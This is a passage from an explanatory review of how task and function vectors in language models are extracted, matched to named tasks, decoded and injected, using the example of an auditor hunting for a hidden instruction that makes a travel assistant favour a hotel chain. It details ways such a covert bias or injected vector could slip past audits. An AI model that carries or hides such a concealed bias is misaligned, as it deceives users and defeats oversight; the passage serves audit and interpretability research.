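| Label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The arrow's vector made almost no difference. The rows for values are better evidence than the rows for labels, because a label is the same in every example and the saved activation might just contain the next word. Values differ between cars, and in one case an activation saved just before "green" led the model to write "gray" for a grey car, so it must have carried something like "give the colour here".

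Tikhonov and colleagues also built 3,096 tasks from a public set of instructions and had another language model grade the answers. A single vector did nearly as well as demonstrations on some tasks, including translating a sentence into French. It failed on others, such as labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech, which again requires an answer with many parts.

### Which layers to record

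The middle layers are the best place to start looking for the task vector. Hendel and colleagues found similar accuracy curves across layers in models of different sizes, and Li and colleagues also got their best results in the middle. Tikhonov and colleagues found a peak at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. But the exact layer depends on the task. In the same model, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024, *Everything Everywhere All at Once*) chose layer 14 for copying and adding numbers and layer 19 for translating them. An auditor who doesn't know the task should therefore record activations from a range of layers.

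That advice applies to vectors that form naturally from a prompt. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly, and these worked at arbitrary layers and positions. An operator can therefore inject a vector outside the middle layers and at positions other than the one just before an answer. In the experiments of Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the best layer for injection could be more than 20 layers from the layer where the answer becomes readable. Auditors who suspect injection have reason to record early layers as well.

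### Several tasks at once

The vectors described so far each represent one task or one step of a task. Xiong and colleagues tested prompts whose demonstrations show different tasks. One prompt contained addition examples in random order, 20 each with answers in numerals, English, French and Spanish, such as "11 + 26 → 37" and "33 + 13 → quarante-six". It ended with a new sum. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four correct answers, multiplying the token probabilities for answers longer than one token.

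They did this with four sets of tasks in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B. In every set, every model typically gave substantial probability to at least two tasks. The split was rarely even. On one addition prompt, Llama gave the numeral a probability of 0.52 and the other three answers between 0.11 and 0.22 each, although all four tasks had the same number of examples.

The researchers also extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama 3 8B. On a two-dimensional plot, a vector from a prompt with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, at a position that depended on the proportion of examples. The plot used axes chosen to separate the tasks, so it may make the pattern look cleaner than it is. A stronger test was to blend two single-task vectors and inject the result:

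v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

Here λ is the first task's share of the blend. The blend made the model assign probability to both answers, but it produced more irrelevant output than a mixed prompt did, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. Blending therefore explains only part of what the model does with mixed demonstrations.

Some examples also affect the function vector more than others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* reports that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. In prompts where two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one rule, the relevant heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one. A few sample comparisons in which chain X beats obviously better hotels might therefore have a disproportionate effect on the vector.

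A mixture can also mean that the model is unsure which single task applies. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial data, such as rolls of dice with different biases. They found that the residual stream h after t tokens was approximately:

h ≈ μ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

μ is the average activation at that position, θₖ is the vector for task k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights βₖ add up to one and approximate the probability of each task given the text so far. As the model sees more rolls, the weight shifts towards the correct die. For tasks outside the training data, the models used directions nearly perpendicular to all the known task vectors, so an auditor who looked only for mixtures of known tasks could miss a new one.

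Someone who expects a single task can easily misread a mixture. Suppose "compare impartially" has the vector (1, 0), "favour chain X" has (0, 1), and the recorded vector is a 70/30 blend, (0.7, 0.3). Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The blend has a similarity of 0.92 with "compare impartially" and 0.39 with "favour chain X", so an auditor who reported only the closest match would miss the second task and pass the system.

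Xiong and colleagues found that a model representing several tasks at once tends to continue with only one after it produces its first token. Activations recorded just before that token may therefore show a competing task that never appears in the reply.

### Rules that apply only to some queries

An operator could also write a conditional instruction, such as "if the guest is travelling for work, put chain X first". In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied a simple rule of this form in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 8B. The rule was to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. In a run where the answer was "dog", they replaced the activation at the last token with one from a run where the answer was "cat".

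In the first comparison, the other run had the same rule but a number of 5 or less. In the second, the number was still above 5 but the rule had "dog" and "cat" swapped. For English prompts in the smaller Gemma model, which has 34 layers, the results were:

| Source of the new activation | Replaced at layer 22 | Replaced at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, condition false | "cat" | "cat" |
| Swapped rule, condition true | "dog" | "cat" |

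At layer 22, the activation carried only whether the condition held, not the swapped rule, so the model still applied the original rule from its own prompt. From layer 23, the activation carried the answer word. Neither activation contained the whole rule. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a similar layer that carried the condition in all three models and all six languages they tested, though its position varied.

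### Which tokens of the travel assistant's reply to record

None of these experiments involved a hidden bias in a long reply, so applying them to the travel assistant is inference. Suppose it writes: "Here are three hotels near the station. 1. X Grand, €140, ten minutes on foot. 2. …" The most promising tokens are those just before a choice that the bias could affect:

- the last token before the reply begins, where the model may already have settled on a ranking
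- the token just before each hotel's name, especially the first
- the token just before a verdict, such as "the best value is"

The price and the walking time are less promising, because the assistant reports them correctly with or without the bias. If the assistant writes out its reasoning before replying, it may choose the ranking in that reasoning, and the auditor would need to examine those tokens as well.

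With the conditional instruction, even the activation at the right token could mislead the auditor. On a question about a family holiday, it might carry only the fact that the guest is not travelling for work, and any honest travel assistant could represent that too. On a business trip, a middle layer might show that the condition holds and a later one might show the name of a hotel, without showing why the assistant chose it. The auditor would do better to record the same tokens across many pairs of queries that differ in one detail, such as the purpose of the trip, and check whether changing that detail consistently favours chain X.

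## How can an unknown vector be matched to a named task?

An auditor who has recorded activations at the right tokens and layers still has only a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers who extract a function vector know which task it carries because they chose the demonstrations, but an auditor of the travel assistant must work out the task from the vector. The auditor can compare it with vectors for known tasks, read it as words through the model's output layer, inject it into other prompts to see what the model does, or break it down into components that researchers have already labelled.

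### Comparing the vector with a library

To build a library, the auditor lists tasks the operator might plausibly have set, such as "compare hotels impartially" and "list the cheapest hotel first". They run the model on many prompts for each task, extract a vector from every run and average the vectors for each task. They then compare the unknown vector u with each average m, usually by cosine similarity:

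cos(u, m) = (u · m) / (|u| × |m|)

Here u · m is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and |u| and |m| are the vectors' lengths. The auditor picks the task with the highest similarity. They could use straight-line distance instead, but that also depends on length, so a vector with the same direction as an average but twice its length would count as a poor match.

The library vectors must come from the same model, layer and token position as the unknown vector, and be extracted by the same method. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 4,096 numbers, but there is no reason to expect the hundredth number to mean the same thing in both models.

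Matching also relies on vectors for the same task lying closer together than vectors for different tasks. Hendel and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the distances in LLaMA 7B. They also plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same kind, such as translation, tended to be near each other. The vector for an unlisted translation task might therefore fall near those for listed translation tasks, which would at least show what kind of task it is.

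The measured distances are better evidence than the t-SNE map, which can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Hendel and colleagues also did not test how often the nearest average vector gave the right task for held-out vectors. An auditor's candidate tasks would be harder to tell apart than translation and capital cities. For example, "compare hotels impartially" and "favour chain X" have the same kind of input, topic and form of answer.

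### When the true task is not in the library

Suppose each activation vector has only three numbers. The library holds two average vectors, (4, 1, 0) for "compare impartially" and (1, 4, 0) for "cheapest first". The auditor records one vector from an honest run and another from a run with the hidden instruction "favour hotels that pay commission", which has no entry in the library.

| Recorded vector | Similarity to "compare impartially" | Similarity to "cheapest first" |
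|---|---|---|
| Honest run, (3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Commission run, (2, 1, 4) | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The closest match is "compare impartially" for both runs. That is correct for the honest run but wrong for the commission run, where it agrees with the operator's declared task and so gives the auditor a reason to pass a biased system. This is the closed-set problem. A method that picks the nearest task on a list will always pick one, even when the true task is not on the list.

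The auditor could refuse any match below a minimum similarity, such as 0.9, so that the commission run counts as unknown. This rule can fail on real activations, though, because they often share a large component whatever the task. Adding a fourth number, 10, to every vector in the example imitates this shared component. The similarity between the commission run and "compare impartially" then rises from 0.48 to 0.92, and the auditor would accept the match.

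Researchers usually deal with this by subtracting an average activation, taken over many different prompts, before comparing vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few dimensions can dominate similarity measures while contributing little to behaviour, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* cites their work in support of the subtraction.

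A low similarity does not rule a task out. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), cited by Nadaf, found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. An operator who injects a vector could therefore pick one with almost no similarity to the library's vector for the same behaviour. Two very similar vectors can also differ in effect. In Nadaf's own experiments, high similarity barely predicted whether a vector extracted with one wording of a task would work on another.

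### Decoding the task in small transformers

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a simpler version of the matching problem. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each chain has its own table of probabilities, so recognising the task means recognising which chain generated the sequence.

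When the set of chains was small enough, the models memorised it. The first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the attention head in the second layer averaged the encodings:

φ = (1/n) × Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here λ is the encoding of one pair, the sum runs over the n pairs so far, and φ is what Gibson and colleagues call the task vector. This vector is the output of an attention block, whereas Hendel and colleagues' recipe uses the residual stream at one layer. The model's last block combines φ with the current symbol to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues replaced φ with the vector from a sequence generated by another chain, the model predicted the next symbol using that chain's probabilities.

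They then tested whether φ encodes how often each pair of symbols occurred or the model's estimate of which known chain produced the symbols. They trained one linear decoder to recover the pair frequencies from φ and another to identify the chain. For comparison, they built vectors specifically to encode one of these and measured how well the other could be decoded from them. The models' own vectors beat this baseline only at identifying the chain, and only when the number of chains was small enough relative to the size of the activations. During training, the information in φ about the chain's identity also grew towards its maximum, which is log₂ 64 = 6 bits for 64 chains.

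This is good evidence that a simple decoder can identify a task from a vector. But the decoder has one output for each training chain, so, like the library, it can't identify tasks outside a fixed set.

These models form a task vector only when the list of training chains is short. With enough chains in training, they developed an induction head instead, which copies repeated patterns. Copying works on chains the model has never seen, because it doesn't require the model to identify the chain. Near the boundary, at 94 chains in one setting, some training runs developed the induction head and others never did.

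Large language models may not divide familiar and unfamiliar tasks in this way. If they do, an unusual hidden instruction would be less likely than a common task to leave a vector that an auditor could match.

### Reading the vector as words

Vocabulary projection needs no library. A model's output layer normally converts the final activation into a score for every token, and an auditor can apply the same step to any vector v of the right length:

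scores = W × norm(v)

W is a table with one row per token, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer. The auditor reads off the highest-scoring tokens. Projection returns only separate tokens, while a language model trained to describe activations could return a sentence.

The table gives some of the top tokens for vectors whose tasks the researchers already knew.

| Task | Source | Some of the top tokens |
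|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Hendel and colleagues | Paris, capital, cities, administrative |
| Previous letter | Hendel and colleagues | e, y, alphabet, preceding |
| French to English | Hendel and colleagues | Mason, latin, Span, English |
| Country to capital | Todd and colleagues | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London |
| Antonym | Todd and colleagues | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate |
| Capitalise a word | Todd and colleagues | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor |

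Words such as "capital", "alphabet" and "preceding" describe the task, and Hendel and colleagues point out that such words never appeared in the prompts. An auditor who saw them could make a good guess at the task. But the relevant words are easier to pick out when you already know the task. Someone who saw "latin" and "Span" next to "English" might guess that the model was translating from Latin or into Spanish.

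Todd and colleagues' function vectors mostly gave examples of possible answers instead of a description of the task. Moscow, Bangkok, Paris and London fit "name this country's capital", but also "name this country's largest city" and "suggest a city to visit". The function vector for translating English into French gave only meaningless fragments.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the words capture what makes a vector work. They took the probabilities that the projection assigned to its top 100 tokens and searched for a new vector v̂ whose own projection D(v̂) matched them:

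v̂ = the v that minimises CE(Q, D(v))

Q is the target distribution over the 100 tokens, and CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. The procedure was repeated with all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the rebuilt vectors were then injected into zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
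| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched their targets almost exactly, yet most of those based on 100 tokens hardly worked. The capitals task was the main exception, though its results varied widely between runs. So two vectors can give practically the same list of words but have very different effects. The list can still help an auditor narrow down the task, but it can't confirm that a vector carries that task.

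Nadaf's vectors were much harder to read. Each is the average residual-stream activation on prompts with demonstrations minus the average on zero-shot prompts. Even vectors that made a model perform the task more than 90% of the time gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task. For a country-to-capital task, this measure counts "Paris" as a hit but "capital" as a miss, so it understates how much a reader might learn. How the vectors are built may also matter, since Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of selected heads and got recognisable words for most tasks.

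### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf's main experiment used vocabulary projection to look for the answer to a query, not the name of the task. It covered 12 tasks in each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf ran each model on zero-shot prompts such as "The capital of France is", projected the residual stream at the last token after every layer, and checked whether the correct answer was among the top ten tokens. In separate runs, Nadaf added the task's vector and measured how often the model gave the correct answer. Each test counted as a success if its accuracy exceeded 10%.

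| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable at some layer | 58 | 3 |
| Answer unreadable at every layer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found that steering sometimes worked even when the answer was not readable. This was more common than the pattern Nadaf had expected, in which the answer was readable but steering failed. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the vector for capitals reached 88% accuracy, but the capital was among the top ten tokens for only 5.6% of countries, even at the best layer.

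The model might hold the answer in a form that its output layer cannot decode directly. To check this, Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the answer from the activations and tested it on inputs it had not seen. The control was an identical probe trained on shuffled answers. On the task of naming an object's colour, the probe had the right colour in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but this is not evidence that the activations contained the answer, because the control did at least as well by choosing among the few common colours.

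After allowing for the control, the nonlinear probe closed five of the ten gaps. The clearest case was naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where success rose from 8% with projection to 91% with the probe. In the other five, neither projection nor the probe recovered the answer.

The count of ten is uncertain. A follow-up check lists 14 such cases. It added a learned correction to the projection at each layer, which resolved one of them. In one of the original ten, steering accuracy was 8.5%, below Nadaf's own threshold.

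The two tests also used different scoring. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but a projected answer counted only if it was the next token. At the last layer, projection gives the model's next-token prediction, so part of the gap may come from correct answers that appeared a token or two later.

None of this shows whether the name of the task was readable. Nadaf looked for the answer, "Paris", but an auditor would want a word that identifies the task, such as "capital". In the travel assistant, finding "X Grand" in a middle layer would add little, because the hotel's name already appears in the reply. The auditor would want a word such as "sponsor" or "prefer".

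Nadaf also projected the activations of steered runs, which is closer to what an auditor looking for an injected vector would do. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the correct colour of an object was readable for 92% of inputs after steering, up from 1% before. In the base Llama model, the correct capital was never readable for more than 8% of inputs, although steering worked. An auditor who relied on projection might therefore notice an injected vector in one family of models and miss it in another.

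### Decoding one head at a time

A full activation mixes many contributions, so researchers have also tried to decode single attention heads. *Attention Mean Fields* (September 2026) converts each head's deviation from its predicted average into words with the J-lens, a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026). This deviation should reflect the particular context.

For one head in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the words matched the document's topic in all eight cases where the head deviated most from its average. The researchers chose these cases for their large deviations, so the head's output may be harder to interpret on more typical text. They present their descriptions of such heads as tentative and could not explain three of the 20 heads with the largest deviations. For the travel assistant, a head that carried only the topic would decode to something like "hotels" whether or not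 there was a hidden instruction.

They also decoded a vector extracted from examples of countries and their capitals. The J-lens ranked every word in GPT-2's vocabulary, and capitals came close to the top whether or not they had appeared in the examples:

| Words | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Capitals shown in the examples | 9 |
| Capitals kept for testing | 37 |
| Other capitals | 34 |
| Unrelated words | about 21,000 |

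An auditor who saw this list would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the vector carries the task "name the capital of this country". When the researchers injected it, GPT-2 named a capital city in response to all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector made GPT-2 answer with a capital without supplying the rule for choosing the right one. Vectors from the larger Gemma 2 2B did not behave this way.

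### Injecting the vector into other prompts

The GPT-2 result shows why it is worth injecting an unknown vector as well as reading it. The auditor adds the vector while the model processes a range of ordinary prompts, compares the output with and without it, and tries to work out what changed. Todd and colleagues did this with known vectors in GPT-J, and some of the changes are easy to interpret:

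| Prompt | Without a vector | With a vector | Task of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "daily" means | every day | tous les jours | English to French |
| The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for | 'connection' or 'relation' | 'lien' | English to French |
| When you think of Netherlands, | tulips, windmills and cheese | Amsterdam | Country to capital |

Someone who didn't know the tasks could probably guess them from a few more examples like these. Even when the prompt asked for a synonym, the antonym vector made GPT-J produce the antonym 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without it. The prompt's format also matters less than one might expect. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other layouts for zero-shot prompts, and their six main vectors still produced correct answers 40% of the time on average, compared with 6% without them.

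The prompts have to suit the task. A prompt about the word "daily" contains no place for the capitals vector to apply to. An auditor who has no idea what a vector does therefore needs a very broad set of prompts. A task such as "favour chain X" would show up only in questions about hotels, and a rule for business travellers only in questions about business trips.

The auditor also has to choose a layer and a strength. Nadaf tried eight strengths, from half the vector's normal size to five times it, at different layers, and reported the best accuracy. Choosing settings this way requires knowing the correct answers, which the auditor doesn't. An auditor could look for settings that change the output consistently without garbling it, but the outputs might point to different tasks at different settings.

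If the vector has no effect, the model may be bad at the task. Nadaf's vector for naming the category a thing belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", worked 90% of the time in the base Gemma model but only 8.5% of the time in the base Llama model. In all six models, vectors worked better for tasks the model already did well without them.

Even a clear effect can fit more than one task. If the vector makes the model answer "Paris" for France and "London" for the United Kingdom, the rule could be "name the capital" or "name the largest city". Asking about Australia would distinguish the two, because its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney. The auditor has to think of both rules before choosing such a query, and the vector may still carry a third rule that agrees with the first on every query they tried.

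With the travel assistant, the auditor could average the activations from recorded runs on many different questions, so that the details of individual questions partly cancel out. They would subtract from this the average for runs under the declared prompt, and inject the difference into a clean copy of the model. They could then repeat the test with swapped chain names on this copy. If chain X came first in 50 of 100 comparisons without the vector and in 80 with it, the auditor would have good evidence of a bias towards chain X.

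Injection lets the auditor examine the recorded activations apart from the rest of the operator's system, and increase the injection strength if the bias is too small to measure. Neither is possible when the same test is run on the assistant's ordinary outputs. But the auditor still has to suspect a brand bias before they think of swapping the names.

### Splitting the vector into features

A library match assigns the whole vector to one task. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to describe it as a sum of parts. This is a small network trained on a very large number of activations from one model, usually at one layer. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a combination of a few of them:

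v ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how active that feature is. Most of the aᵢ are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (April 2025), Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues applied this method to in-context learning in Gemma 1 2B. They found that a few features can approximate a task vector. Some of these are task-execution features, and injecting the direction of one can be enough to make the model perform the task in a zero-shot prompt. They also found task-detecting features, which activate earlier in the prompt, where an example shows the task already completed. The detecting features help activate the execution features through the attention heads and other blocks.

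This distinction might help an auditor tell whether demonstrations or an injected vector set the task. Demonstrations should activate both kinds of feature, whereas a vector injected just before the answer could activate an execution feature with no detecting feature before it. But an instruction might do the same, because it sets a task without showing any completed examples.

Features can also describe a combination of tasks that is not in any library. In the three-number example, the vector from the commission run was (2, 1, 4). The two library averages use only the first two numbers, so even the best mixture of them accounts for 24% of the vector's squared length. A dictionary with a feature for the third number could account for the rest, and that feature might be labeled something like "paid promotion". If no feature fits, the auditor can still tell from the large remainder that something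 is missing.

But the dictionary is also a finite list, and someone has to train it for the particular model and layer. Kharlapenko and colleagues also needed to know the task to produce their short lists of features. They adjusted each feature's weight so that the rebuilt vector still led the model to the correct answers, which an auditor would not have.

The labels are another source of error. Nadaf cites a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that change the output when researchers steer with them. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore misdescribe what the feature makes the model do. For the travel assistant, features labelled "hotel brands" and "recommendations" would be active even in an honest comparison. The auditor would have to compare their activity with and without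 chain X in the list, then inject the features that differ to see whether they move chain X up the ranking.

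## Can a vector pass the standard checks and carry the wrong task?

An auditor who matches an unknown vector to a library entry relies on that entry's label. The label names the task in the demonstrations, but the vector extracted from them may carry a different task. Researchers usually check that the model can do the task, that the vector is stable and that injecting it improves the model's answers. In August 2026, a study on the forum LessWrong, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, described vectors that passed all three checks but carried the wrong task.

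### Shifting months

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and twelve tasks. Each task moves a month forward by k places around the calendar, with k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, the prompt pairs March with June and April with July, and the correct answer for November is February.

The original question was whether the twelve function vectors lie on a circle, as models' representations of the months themselves do. They did not. To separate the effect of the month names from that of the tasks, the researchers also extracted vectors from prompts that used only some of the months. They had six sets of months in all and applied the same three checks to each:

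- **The model does the task.** They measured accuracy on prompts with demonstrations. With all twelve months, the model scored 0.38 on its weakest shift. With only January to June, it scored 0.83.
- **The vector is stable.** They extracted each vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and compared the two. Cosine similarity was 0.98 for the full set and slightly higher, about 0.99, for the smaller sets.
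- **Injection helps.** Without demonstrations, the model repeated the month in the query and scored 0.08. With vectors from the worst set, accuracy rose to 0.26 and the correct answer became 3.3 times as likely.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that vectors from four of the six sets mostly made the model name the month just before or after the one in the query, regardless of how large the shift was. For example, when asked to move February forward by five months, the model would answer "January" or "March" instead of "July".

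They measured this with a margin:

margin = share of correct answers − share of neighbouring months

Suppose an auditor injects the vector for a shift of three into four prompts:

| Query | Correct answer | Model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | May | May | Correct |
| June | September | July | Neighbour |
| September | December | August | Neighbour |
| November | February | March | Neither |

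The margin is 1/4 − 2/4 = −0.25. A vector that always performs the intended shift scores +1, and one that always gives a neighbour scores −1. The researchers left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, because for those the correct answer is a neighbour or the query month itself. These are the average margins for the other nine shifts:

| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, weakest shift | Margin with the vector |
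|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The September–December vectors produced a neighbouring month 95% of the time, yet average accuracy more than tripled. Averaging over all twelve shifts hid this failure. A model that repeats the query month is right only when the shift is 0, so its accuracy is 1/12, or 0.08. Suppose the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always lead to the correct answer and the other nine never do. Accuracy is then 3/12, or 0.25, close to the reported 0.26. Scoring each shift separately would have revealed the failure.

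### What went wrong with the month vectors

The model had learned the task from these prompts and was not just copying, because it also gave correct answers for months that did not appear in the examples. A vector that copied pairs from the examples should have worked best on the months it came from, but the vectors from the September to December set had a margin of exactly −1 on queries from those months. The researchers tried 672 settings, including other layers and strengths, and none gave a faulty vector a positive margin.

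The researchers attribute the error to the number of distinct months in each prompt. They suggest that a prompt repeating the same three months leaves the task underdetermined, so the vector encodes a blend of two familiar tasks, "next item" and "previous item". This can't be the full explanation, because the model computed the correct shift from the same prompts. Either averaging over prompts removed the information about the shift, or that information is in components that the extraction left out.

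The comparison is also confounded, because all four failing sets are unbroken stretches of the calendar and the nine-month set is not. In a stretch such as September to December, most of the example months are next to each other, which might itself favour "neighbouring month". Testing a set such as January, April, July and October would help separate the two explanations.

The study covers one model and one family of tasks, and it is a forum post without peer review, although the researchers published their code. The finding also applies only to vectors extracted with Todd and colleagues' method. Vectors extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method had negative margins even when the examples covered all twelve months, so there was no working vector to compare the others with. It is unclear how often other tasks go wrong in this way, but a single clear case is enough to show that the three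 checks do not establish which task a vector carries.

The travel assistant's auditor could make the same mistake. Suppose they build a library entry for "cheapest hotel first" from a few dozen comparisons that reuse the same five hotels, and a chain X hotel is the cheapest in nearly every comparison. The vector might carry "chain X first" instead. It would be stable, and injecting it would put the cheapest hotel first more often. If the operator's hidden instruction matched this entry, the auditor would report a harmless preference for low prices.

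### What a single vector cannot express

More varied demonstrations may not help if a task is too complex for one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that an injected task vector acts like one extra demonstration, blended from the original ones. If the prompt pairs inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ, all written as vectors, the blended demonstration is:

x* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and y* = Σ βᵢyᵢ

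The number βᵢ is the weight of demonstration i. The researchers worked out the consequences for a simplified transformer, in which attention is linear. Given this one demonstration and a new query x, it predicts, up to a constant factor:

ŷ = y* (x* · x)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the query can change the prediction's length or flip its sign, but the prediction always lies along y*. Mathematicians call this a rank-one map.

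Such a map cannot handle most tasks that must work in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". Suppose it turns x into y and y back into x. Both outputs lie along y*, so y must be a multiple of x, say y = cx. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c², which must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks it can perform are copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x).

To test this in a real language model, the researchers gave Llama 7B prompts that mixed ten demonstrations of a task and its reverse. Every query still had only one correct answer.

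| Task | Vector, one direction at a time | Vector, both directions mixed | Demonstrations, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 and 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Verb and its "-ing" form | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 and 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| English and French | 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Antonyms | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Copying a letter | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |

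The upper-case task is the clearest example. The model got every answer right from demonstrations, but with the vector it could give the right letter without reliably capitalizing it. The translation result is weaker evidence, since the model did poorly even with demonstrations. Copying and antonyms are the exceptions the theory predicts, provided that words with opposite meanings have roughly opposite representations.

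The theory can't be literally true of Llama, though. If every prediction lay along the same line, one vector could not produce both "Paris" and "Tokyo", but task vectors for capitals do. A large model has nonlinear layers and stored facts that the simplified transformer lacks. The experiments are still good evidence that a single vector can fail on a task that the model performs well from the prompt.

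*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* separately supports one part of the conjecture, the idea of a blend. In Gemma 2 2B, its weighted sums of single-example vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the whole prompt's function vector, and injecting the sums recovered most of that vector's effect. These results do not show that the blend acts like a single demonstration.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that injecting several vectors instead of one improved accuracy only slightly. It replaced the activation at every arrow in prompts that still contained demonstrations, using Llama 13B. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. Having too few vectors is therefore probably not the only problem.

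Mixing task vectors from a library also has limits. Yan and colleagues found that new tasks fell outside the mixtures of known task vectors in small transformers, and proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. Mixtures of K task vectors span at most K − 1 dimensions. If the predictions needed for new tasks vary in many more independent ways than that, the model has to represent some of those tasks outside the mixtures. The proof assumes that a small change in an activation can cause only a limited change in the prediction.

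### The same recipe in other models

A method that produces a good vector in one model may produce a useless one in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation to and from English for four other languages. For each model and task, they compared accuracy with an injected vector to accuracy with five demonstrations.

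| Share of the accuracy with demonstrations | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 47% of combinations | 76% | 69% |
| More than 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| More than 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| More than 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in most combinations. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads helped a lot, but about a quarter of combinations still fell short of half. These figures are optimistic because they use the best result from each search.

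The number of heads mattered more than the original GPT-J experiments suggested. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and kept improving up to 512 heads. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few heads carry the task. Translation out of English also needed more heads than translation into English.

Training models to follow instructions after pretraining made function vectors work better on average and task vectors work worse. Da Silva and colleagues found no general pattern in the models' architectures that explained which models would respond. Task vectors were more stable in larger models, though, and all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well.

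Nadaf found similarly large differences between two models. The vector for capitalising a word worked every time in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B but only 6% of the time in the base version of Mistral 7B. The vector for capitals of countries worked 100% of the time in Gemma and 48% in Mistral. The antonym vector worked well in both.

An auditor therefore needs to test every entry in the exact model under audit, including its fine-tuned version. Some tasks will have no working vector in that model. If "favour chain X" is one of them, the auditor can't tell from the lack of a match with that entry whether the operator gave the instruction.

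Da Silva and colleagues compared the model's accuracy after injection with its accuracy when given demonstrations, which is also a stricter check than comparing it with no vector. The September–December month vectors reached 0.26, compared with 0.08 without a vector and at least 0.54 on every shift with demonstrations. The vectors therefore recovered less than half of the model's accuracy with demonstrations. That shortfall would have been a warning, although it would not have revealed the neighbouring-month task.

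### Operations that depend on the input

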